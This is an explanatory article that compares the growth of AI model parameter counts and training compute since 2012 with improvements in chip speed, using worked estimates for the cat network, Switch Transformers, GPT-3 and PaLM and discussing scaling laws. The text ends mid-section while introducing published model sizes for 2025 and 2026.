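# Growth in AI model size and training compute since 2012, compared with gains in hardware

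## What is being compared: parameters, training compute and hardware speed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training determines these numbers. The network works through examples, and a procedure measures the error in each answer and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Since 2012, the largest networks and the amount of arithmetic used to train them have both grown enormously. The chips that do the arithmetic have also become faster, but not at the same rate.

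People often compare AI growth with hardware growth informally by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In 2012 Google trained a network with about one billion parameters that learned to respond to images of cats. By 2021 language models, which write text by predicting what comes next, had passed one trillion. An article from the IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, gave 1.6 trillion for Google's Switch model and 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only recently set the record. By this comparison, model size grew at least 1,000-fold in about a decade, far more than most people expect of computer chips.

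A parameter count measures a model's size and a chip specification measures a chip's speed, so the two can't be compared directly. Relating them requires a third quantity, training compute, and two short formulas.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that are adjusted during training. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up roughly 700 gigabytes on a disc, or four bytes each, so the parameter count primarily measures how much a model stores. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Three English words come to about four tokens.

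A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip speed is the number of FLOP a chip can do per second, written FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the total with the rate, partly because the plural "FLOPs" looks almost the same as the rate "FLOPS". The chips compared here are accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are built or adapted for neural-network arithmetic.

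Training compute is only part of the computing a company pays for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, counts only the compute used to train the final version of a system in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on how AI companies should estimate compute for legal purposes likewise exclude exploratory research and failed attempts at generating training data.

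### Why training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a one-line estimate gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to compare models of very different sizes on one scale. The European Commission now offers it to companies as one of two standard methods for estimating training compute.

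The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces the network's prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then works from the error back through the network layer by layer. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that training can change them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each of these calculations is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six. Epoch AI also derived the two-to-one ratio of backward to forward work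 for most layers and checked it by experiment.

A small example comes from the Google researcher Noam Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*. Take one billion parameters and one billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

To finish the job in a day (86,400 seconds), the hardware must sustain about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Shazeer rounds this up to 10¹⁴ and matches it to one second-generation cloud TPU, at $1.35 an hour. If the model and the data are each 100 times bigger, the job takes 10,000 times as much compute, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Even over a week, that requires a supercomputer sustaining about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

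If developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model with 1,000 times the parameters would need 1,000,000 times the compute. If they keep the amount of data fixed, it would need only 1,000 times as much. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine compute, and a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. In the European Commission's worked examples, one unnamed model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

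The rule ignores most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the text. That compute grows with the square of the text's length, but How To Scale Your Model estimates that it starts to dominate at around 64,000 tokens for a large model, so the omission matters little when training on shorter texts. The rule is less reliable for image networks. Many of them apply the same parameters repeatedly at different places in a picture, so Epoch AI counts connections in the network instead of parameters. The 2012 network learned from images, so applying the rule to its one billion parameters would not give a sound estimate.

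### Stored parameters and working parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them, typically two per layer. Developers can therefore add experts to increase the total number of parameters while keeping the compute per token about the same.

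A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Putting the total into the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 18. The hardware still has to hold all the parameters, however, and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that using more experts adds little compute but can push memory needs to prohibitive levels.

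*Scaling AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the models with over a trillion parameters as mixtures of experts. The largest dense models publicly known when it appeared had around 540 billion. Comparing only dense models would give a gain of about 540 times since 2012, and comparing active parameters might give much less. The figure of 1,000 times measures growth in the number of parameters models store, and gives little idea of how much more arithmetic the chips had to do.

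### How compute can outgrow the chips

Training compute also has a hardware side:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

There is no theory in this. It is an identity, like distance equals speed times time, and it gives a second way to estimate compute when a developer reveals the hardware but not the data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works it through for ImageGPT, an image model of 2020. Its developers reported about 2,500 V100-days, that is, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days, which already combines the number of chips with the time. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. On the assumption that the chips achieved 30% of it:

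2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The share of peak achieved is usually called utilization. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the manual for a software package for training language models, defines it as the FLOP per second that the model's own calculations require, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP per second. Real runs fall well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and not every calculation divides evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Engineers who start at 25% can gain at most a factor of four, and in practice less, so utilization cannot explain growth in training compute of thousands of times.

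Peak speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally whatever its format, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. This convention is reasonable, but it means that part of the growth in measured FLOP comes from switching to operations on shorter numbers.

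The Commission asks companies, which know the details of their own training runs, to estimate compute to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it considers it accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, and "speculative" if to within a factor of about 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because the details of the hardware and training time came second-hand. An error of a factor of 3 hardly affects a trend in which compute grew by a factor of thousands, but it can change the ranking of two models released in the same year.

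The hardware identity also explains, in outline, the puzzle in the informal comparison. Chip speed is only one of its four terms, and their growth rates multiply. Epoch AI measured the terms separately from 2018 on for frontier models, those with the most training compute at the time of their release. Peak speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53, which together give growth of about 3.6 times a year. Using only models with all three figures on record gives 4.3, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly. Utilization seems to have risen slightly, by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but that estimate rests on only 22 models. On these numbers, better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers got most of the rest by using more chips and running them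 for longer.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If something grows by a factor of F in T years, its yearly factor is F^(1/T). A thousandfold gain in ten years is therefore a yearly factor of 1,000^(1/10), or about 2, which means doubling every year. If something doubles every M months, its yearly factor is 2^(12/M).

Chip progress is usually measured against Moore's law. *AI and Compute*, a report on how much longer computing power can drive AI progress, describes it as the observation that the computational power of a single microchip tends to double every two years. At that rate, computational power grows by a factor of about 1.41 (2^(1/2)) in one year and 32 (2^5) in ten.

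| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.41 | 32 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | about 1,000 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | about 1,000,000 |

The lower rows reflect real trends in AI. Our World in Data reports that since 2010, parameter counts have doubled about once a year and training compute about every six months. Modest differences in yearly growth become large over a decade. A yearly factor of 1.41 produces 32-fold growth in that time, while a factor of 2.0 produces about 1,000-fold growth.

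The choice of dates also affects the comparison. From 2012 to 2021 is nine years rather than ten, and a thousandfold gain in nine years means growth of 2.15 times a year. Moore's law gives a 23-fold gain over the same nine years. The gain in parameters was therefore about 31 times the Moore's law gain if it took ten years, and about 44 times if it took nine.

Moore's law is only a benchmark, and accelerators may have improved faster or slower than it over any given period. The evidence has to establish how much parameters, training compute and chip speed each grew. It also has to show whether compute outgrew chip speed because developers used more hardware, trained for longer or made better use of the same machines. Finally, it has to show whether developers can keep getting more from that source at a similar rate.

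## Individual training runs: the 2012 cat network and the first trillion-parameter models

The network with one billion parameters came out of an experiment on learning without labels. To build a face detector at the time, engineers normally had people label a large set of pictures by whether they contained faces. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled pictures alone. They released the paper in December 2011 and presented it at a conference the following June, which is why most accounts date the network to 2012.

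### How the cat network worked

The researchers took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network was an autoencoder, which turns each image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduced the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, so the images needed no labels. It also reduced a penalty that grouped similar features and kept most of the groups close to zero for any one image.

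The network had nine layers, grouped into three identical stages of three. The first layer in each stage detected patterns in 18-by-18-pixel patches. The second combined neighbouring results, so that a small shift in a pattern made little difference, and the third evened out local contrast. Each neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, connected only to a small region of the layer below.

Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of parameters at every location in the picture. Le and colleagues instead gave each location its own parameters, hoping the network would learn to handle more kinds of variation than changes in position. This also made the network much bigger, since a convolutional network of the same shape would have had far fewer than a billion parameters.

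Each copy of the model ran on 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. The team trained five copies at once, each on a fifth of the images. Each copy sent its parameter updates to central servers and fetched the latest parameters without waiting for the other copies, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. Training took three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total.

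### How the researchers found the cat neuron

After training, the researchers searched the network for a neuron that had learned to detect cats without being designed to. They showed the network 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For each neuron, they tried 20 cut-off values, counted every response above the cut-off as a "cat", and kept the cut-off that gave the most correct answers. The cat neuron was the one with the most correct answers at its best cut-off.

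The network's best cat-detecting neuron classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly. A program that always answered "no cat" would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron was a fairly weak detector. The researchers chose it using the same pictures they scored it on, which somewhat inflated its result, but they chose their baselines the same way. The best of 100,000 simple image filters scored between 67% and 68%, and the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network scored 66.0%, so most of the improvement over always answering "no cat" came from training.

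The evidence is better for the face neuron, which scored 81.7% on a similar test. When the researchers retrained the network without any images in which standard software could find a face, the best score fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter. The network had evidently learned about faces from those in the videos. The team also computed the inputs that would most strongly activate the face and cat neurons, and these looked like a blurred human face and a blurred cat.

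The network's result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mattered more to other researchers. Le and colleagues added a classifier on top of the trained network and adjusted the whole thing using ImageNet's labels. It sorted photographs into about 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the previous best and less than 0.005% for random guessing. The researchers described this as a 70% relative improvement. However, the same network reached 13.6% without first training on unlabelled pictures, so about two thirds of the gain came from its size and design and only a third from those pictures.

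### An unusual starting point

With a billion parameters, the cat network was unusually large for 2012. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Google's announcement of the work, Dean and Ng (2012) put most networks of the time at 1 to 10 million connections, which makes the cat network 100 to 1,000 times larger. The trillion-parameter models of 2021 were at least 100,000 times larger than an ordinary 2012 network.

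AlexNet, from the same year, had far more influence on what came next. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built this convolutional network, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. It had about 60 million parameters, roughly a seventeenth of the cat network's total, and it trained on two gaming graphics cards for five to six days. Each card had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If they achieved 30% of it, the hardware identity gives:

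2 cards × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Whether the cat network used more compute than this or less is surprisingly hard to say.

### Estimating the cat network's compute

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per example is unreliable for most image networks, but the cat network is an exception. Every connection had its own parameter, which the network used only once per image, so the rule works here after all. With 10⁹ parameters and 10⁷ images, one pass through the data takes:

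C ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Le and colleagues do not give the number of passes through the training data, so the estimate for one pass is best treated as a minimum. If the network saw each image ten times, the total would be 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about the same as AlexNet's.

The hardware gives a ceiling. A server processor core of the period could run at about 2.5 billion cycles a second and do up to eight operations per cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. This is an assumption, since the paper gives only the number of cores. Three days is 259,200 seconds, so:

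16,000 cores × 259,200 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The ceiling is about 1,400 times the floor, and the true figure is probably well below the ceiling. The five copies of the model occupied only 845 of the 1,000 machines, and some cores in each machine read data or handled communication instead of doing arithmetic. The ceiling would also require about 1,400 passes through the data. The network updated its parameters after every 100 images, so each copy would have had to make more than 100 updates a second across 169 machines on an ordinary network, which is hard to believe. Researchers later repeated the experiment on a few machines with GPUs, which also suggests a lower figure.

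The geometric midpoint of the range is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which could be off by a factor of up to 40 in either direction. An estimate based only on these two bounds would be slightly too uncertain for the "speculative" label in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database, which allows errors of up to a factor of 30.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to the training compute of 91 notable models from 2012 to 2022. The line begins at about 10¹⁷ FLOP. One pass of the cat network comes close to that, so its compute may have been fairly ordinary for 2012, even though its size was extreme.

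### The first models with a trillion parameters

Unlike the cat network, the first trillion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token.

Google first came close to a trillion parameters with a translation model built with the software described in *GShard* (2020), which splits a very large model across many chips. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had 619 billion parameters and used 0.25% of them, or about 1.5 billion, for each token. Google trained it in about three days.

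In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described a model with more than a trillion parameters. The largest version, Switch-C, had 1,571 billion, which most accounts round to 1.6 trillion, and used about 0.1% of them for each token.

In June of that year the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a still larger model, WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tsinghua University, where the project's leader Jie Tang is a professor, called it the largest natural-language AI model in the world. According to Tsinghua KEG's page *GLM-130B*, Tang's group built it by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. The full model thus has about 365 times as many parameters as the dense one. The group added that mixtures of experts do not perform as well as dense models of the same total size, and it made its next model, GLM-130B, dense,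 with 130 billion parameters.

Tang told the podcast Eye on AI (2022) that his team had already trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, far more than 1.75 trillion. He said they had not trained it to convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement. Anyone with enough memory can set up a huge model and train it briefly. Counting such models would put the growth in parameters since 2012 at 100,000 times, but that figure would be almost useless as a measure of progress in computing or AI.

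### How Switch sends each token to one expert

Switch is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a block called a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately using the same parameters. Fedus and colleagues replaced this block with many copies, the experts, each with its own parameters. Switch-C has 2,048 of them. For each token, the layer then does the following:

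1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, 2,080 of them in Switch-C. A small set of parameters called the router multiplies this list by a matrix to produce one score for each expert.
2. The router turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If expert i has the score hᵢ, its probability is pᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ), where the sum covers all the experts.
3. The token goes to the expert with the highest probability and to no other.
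4. That expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies the result by the expert's probability.

The router can't learn without the multiplication in the last step. Training works by making small adjustments, but picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing choice. Multiplying by the probability means that a small change in the router's parameters changes the output slightly, so training can measure whether the change helped.

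Earlier designs sent each token to at least two experts. Shazeer and others had argued in 2017 that a router could learn only by comparing the results of two or more experts. Fedus and colleagues tested this on models with 128 experts, all on the same hardware. Their best version with one expert per token took 62.8 hours to reach a fixed level of quality, compared with 68.7 hours for the best version with two experts per token and 131.1 hours for T5-Large, a dense model.

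There is a practical difficulty, which is that tokens don't spread themselves evenly. The chips require a fixed amount of work for each expert, so each expert gets a fixed number of slots:

slots per expert = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

Suppose there are eight tokens and four experts. With a capacity factor of 1, each expert has two slots. If three tokens choose the same expert, one of them skips it and passes to the next layer unchanged. With a capacity factor of 1.5, each expert has three slots and all three tokens fit, but empty slots at the other experts waste memory and computation. In the experiments, typically fewer than 1% of tokens skipped their expert.

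To keep the load even, the researchers added a penalty to the training error:

penalty = 0.01 × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. If every expert gets an equal share, the sum is 1/N and the penalty is 0.01. If the router sent every token to one expert with probability 1, the sum would be 1 and the penalty in Switch-C would be about 20, far more than the ordinary training error of about 1.

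### Why a trillion parameters did not require record compute

Switch sends each token to only one expert per layer, so its extra experts added hardly any arithmetic. Switch-C had about 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion, but used about a seventh as many FLOP to process the same text.

The extra experts do need memory. Fedus and colleagues placed each expert on its own processor core, so the model's size increased with the number of cores. Patterson and colleagues report that the Switch run used 1,024 TPU chips. Each chip has two cores, which gives one core for each of the 2,048 experts. A jump in such a model's parameter count therefore comes from using more chips, each with its own memory, and has very little to do with how fast the chips calculate.

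Patterson and colleagues also calculated the compute of the run from measurements inside Google. The chips sustained an average of 34.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 28% of their peak, for 27 days:

1,024 chips × 27 days × 86,400 seconds × 34.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 8.2 × 10²² FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3, which is dense. The rule of six yields 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to OpenAI's published total of 3.14 × 10²³. Switch had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a quarter of the compute. It also used less compute than Meena, a Google chatbot from a year before Switch. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, about 1/600 as many as Switch, but it used all of them on every token, and its training took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

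The figure for Switch may even overstate the compute the model itself required. For a model with about 1.57 billion active parameters, 8.2 × 10²² FLOP would correspond to nearly nine trillion training tokens under the rule of six. Fedus and colleagues imply that T5-XXL trained on about one trillion. If Switch-C trained on the same number, the rule gives about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ninth of the measured total. The measurement includes everything the chips did, such as processing empty slots, but the capacity factors in the experiments ran from 1 to 2, so empty slots can't account for most of the difference. Perhaps the run used many more tokens than T5-XXL's. In either case, Switch used less compute than GPT-3, by a factor between 4 and 35.

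Fedus and colleagues argued that adding parameters improves a model even when the arithmetic per token stays fixed, and their results support this. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached a given accuracy at predicting text four times as fast as T5-XXL with the same computing resources. Another of their models, Switch-XXL, had about a quarter as many parameters (395 billion) but did about seven times as much arithmetic per token. Switch-XXL was better at predicting text and scored 89.6 on a test of reading comprehension, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C.

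### What happened to the thousandfold gain

The table compares four large models with the cat network. Its last two columns show each model's compute divided by the lower and upper bounds for the cat network, 6 × 10¹⁶ and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. PaLM is a dense 2022 model that Google trained across two TPU pods. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the rule of six corresponds to about 770 billion tokens.

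| Model | Stored parameters, relative to cat network | Active parameters, relative to cat network | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio, using the floor | Compute ratio, using the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard translation model | 619 | 1.5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 220,000 | 160 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 | 1.6 | 8.2 × 10²² | 1.4 million | 990 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.2 million | 3,800 |
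| PaLM | 540 | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 42 million | 30,000 |

Only Switch shows a gain of more than 1,000 times, and only in the column for stored parameters; the dense models are well below that. If we count just the parameters used for each token, Switch was 1.6 times the size of the cat network. Moore's law implies a 23-fold improvement in chips over the same nine years. By this measure, model size grew far more slowly than chips improved, which is the opposite of what the informal comparison suggests.

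PaLM used 42 million times the training compute of a single pass of the cat network through its data. The ratio between the full training runs is uncertain because the cat network's total compute is known only as a range. The ratio is about one million using the middle of that range and 30,000 using the top, and it exceeds a million only if the cat network made fewer than about 40 passes. Even a 30,000-fold increase over a decade is growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with 1.41 times a year, or 32-fold over the decade, under Moore's law. Training compute therefore grew much faster than Moore's law even if the highest estimate for the cat network is correct.

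Compute grew much more than model size because the later models also trained on far more data. PaLM had 540 times as many parameters as the cat network, and it processed about 77,000 times as many tokens as the cat network had images. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 42-million-fold increase in compute. A token and an image are very different, but each counts as one example in the formula.

### Why two runs do not make a trend

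These ratios all depend on the choice of models. If the starting point is AlexNet instead of the cat network, Switch's gain in stored parameters rises from about 1,600 times to about 26,000 times, and GPT-3's rises from 175 times to about 2,900 times. The compute ratio for PaLM becomes about five million. None of these figures is more correct than the others. The cat network became a popular starting point partly because its parameter count, one billion, is a round number and partly because its cat detection is memorable.

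A ratio between two runs also doesn't show how growth happened between them. It could have been steady, or it could have come in one jump when a company decided to spend more, and these would suggest very different futures. Sevilla and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting lines to many models at once, so that no single unusual model could determine the slope.

Measured growth in model size depends on which model ends the comparison, even among dense models of about the same date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also lists Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and two models from its sister company DeepMind, Gopher with 280 billion and Chinchilla with 70 billion. Their training compute was almost identical, between 5.5 × 10²³ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, because the smaller models trained on more text. Model size grew 280-fold from the cat network to Gopher but only 70-fold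 to Chinchilla, although Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher.

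## Surveys of model size: parameter counts from 2012 to 2026

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives parameter counts for 238 notable machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022. A system qualified as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, wide acceptance as historically important, a record result on a relevant test, or a role in an important product such as a major search engine. The researchers included only the largest model in each paper. About 80% of the systems date from after 2010, so the survey is much more informative about that period than about earlier decades.

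Parameter counts suit this kind of survey because outsiders can usually work them out from a model's published design, even when the developer doesn't state them. Estimates of training compute are less certain.

### Slow growth to 2018, then a jump

Until 2018, model size grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. This is a factor of about 1.26 a year, or a doubling roughly every three years. From 2018 to 2022, it grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 8, and doubled every four months. According to Villalobos and colleagues, language models grew by seven orders of magnitude up to 2018 and by another five in the next four years.

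The increase of five orders of magnitude is measured from about 30 million parameters, where the earlier trend ends, to about two trillion, the top of the later range. The line fitted to all the models from those four years rises more slowly, by a factor of about 4,000 (3.6 orders of magnitude).

If the trend grew by a factor of 1.26 a year and reached 30 million parameters in 2018, it was at about 8 million in 2012, less than a hundredth of the cat network's size.

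Over the next six years the trend rose only fourfold. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*), about an eighth as many as the cat network. GPT-3 followed two years later with 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT. Almost all of the growth from a billion parameters to a trillion therefore happened after 2018, so a steady doubling every year describes it badly.

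Vision models grew more evenly, by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2022, and none in the survey had more than 70 billion parameters. The informal comparison starts with a vision model, the cat network, and ends with a language model, Switch, from a field where models grew much faster.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

A single trend line fits model sizes after 2018 poorly, explaining only 31% of the variation. Villalobos and colleagues found that the models fell into two groups with few in between. Model size grew about threefold a year among the 102 models below 20 billion parameters but showed no trend among the 27 above 70 billion. On this reading, the size of the largest models jumped once, in 2020, when GPT-3 came out ten times larger than any earlier language model, and then levelled off. The researchers warn that dividing a small sample by both date and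 size risks finding patterns in noise.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they fitted an exponential trend with random scatter and used it to generate 10,000 artificial datasets. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. When they repeated the test with only language models, where the gap mostly lies, the probability was 2%. The second figure is the better guide, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

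One possible cause is limited GPU memory. A single GPU of the period could hold about 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion. Training anything larger efficiently meant splitting the model across machines, which communicate over a slower network. That takes a lot of engineering, and a team that has already done that work has little reason to stop at 30 billion. However, the practitioners the researchers contacted did not mention this as a major factor. EleutherAI, a research collective, said it stopped at 20 billion because a model of that size could still run on one GPU.

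Villalobos and colleagues thought competition was the best-supported explanation for the gap. After GPT-3, a team that wanted to set records in generating text needed either a model of similar size or a new idea, and most of the smaller models in the survey had other aims. But if competition were the cause, a gap should follow every large jump in size, and none appeared after an earlier tenfold jump, to Word2Vec.

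*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos et al., 2022) identified a scarcity of language models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos et al. expected this gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it has. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested 19 dense models from developers who publish parameter counts, and six of them have between 24 and 35 billion parameters.

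### Why 1,000 times the parameters can need a million times the compute

Developers with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Developers can use them to find the combination of model size and text with the lowest predicted error for their budget.

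Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential answer in 2020. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, they found that the best split follows roughly:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

According to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), ten times the compute should be used to train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. This advice favoured very large models. GPT-3, from the same year, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

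In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer, now called the Chinchilla scaling law:

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

Parameters and training data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which performed better than the much larger Gopher for about the same compute. The DeepMind team thought the earlier result from Kaplan's group was wrong partly because the group had not adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, to suit the length of each training run.

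The two laws call for very different amounts of compute when parameters increase a thousandfold. Under Kaplan's law, the data should grow about 13 times, so compute grows about 13,000 times (1,000 × 13). Under Chinchilla's law, the data should also grow 1,000 times, so compute grows a million times. A developer who moves from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's without more compute therefore trains a smaller model.

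Both laws minimise the cost of training and ignore the cost of running the model afterwards. Running a dense model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, because it needs only the forward pass. If users put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total is:

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has used as much compute as training it. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla recommends. This practice, which researchers call overtraining, makes training less efficient, but each later use of the model takes less compute.

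Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both come in a 70-billion-parameter version, although Llama 3 used much more training compute. The European Commission gives a far more extreme example, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### The reversal after GPT-4

OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Erdil, who was a researcher at Epoch AI, uses the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of GPT-3. He calculated that models would have approached 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if the trend had continued. He estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model by then, had about 200 billion, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion.

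He inferred these sizes from speed and price. To generate each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model of the same design is faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo.

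Erdil then used an Epoch AI model of running costs to estimate how quickly Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price matched those of a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He said the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also depends on GPT-4's unconfirmed size, OpenAI's profit margin, and GPT-4o having a similar proportion of active parameters to GPT-4.

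Erdil's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens a second. A well-optimised system might just be able to serve the full GPT-4 at that price and speed, but without a profit. Since Anthropic presumably profits on each token, Erdil assumed that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4.

Models with published sizes give firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both scored higher overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Developers could therefore match GPT-4 with far fewer parameters, whatever the exact size of GPT-4o.

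Erdil thought the surge in demand after ChatGPT had pushed companies towards overtraining, and that the move from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's had pushed in the same direction. He also cited distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Reasoning models added to the incentive by making cheap tokens more valuable, since they may write ten tokens of working for every token the user sees. Developers had also begun to generate training text with other models, which let them increase the compute behind a model without making it larger.

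### Published sizes in 2025 and 2026

The largest published sizes now come mostly from Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models are mixtures of experts, and their developers generally report both total and active parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2025. DeepSeek's figures come from its technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and its September announcement of V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

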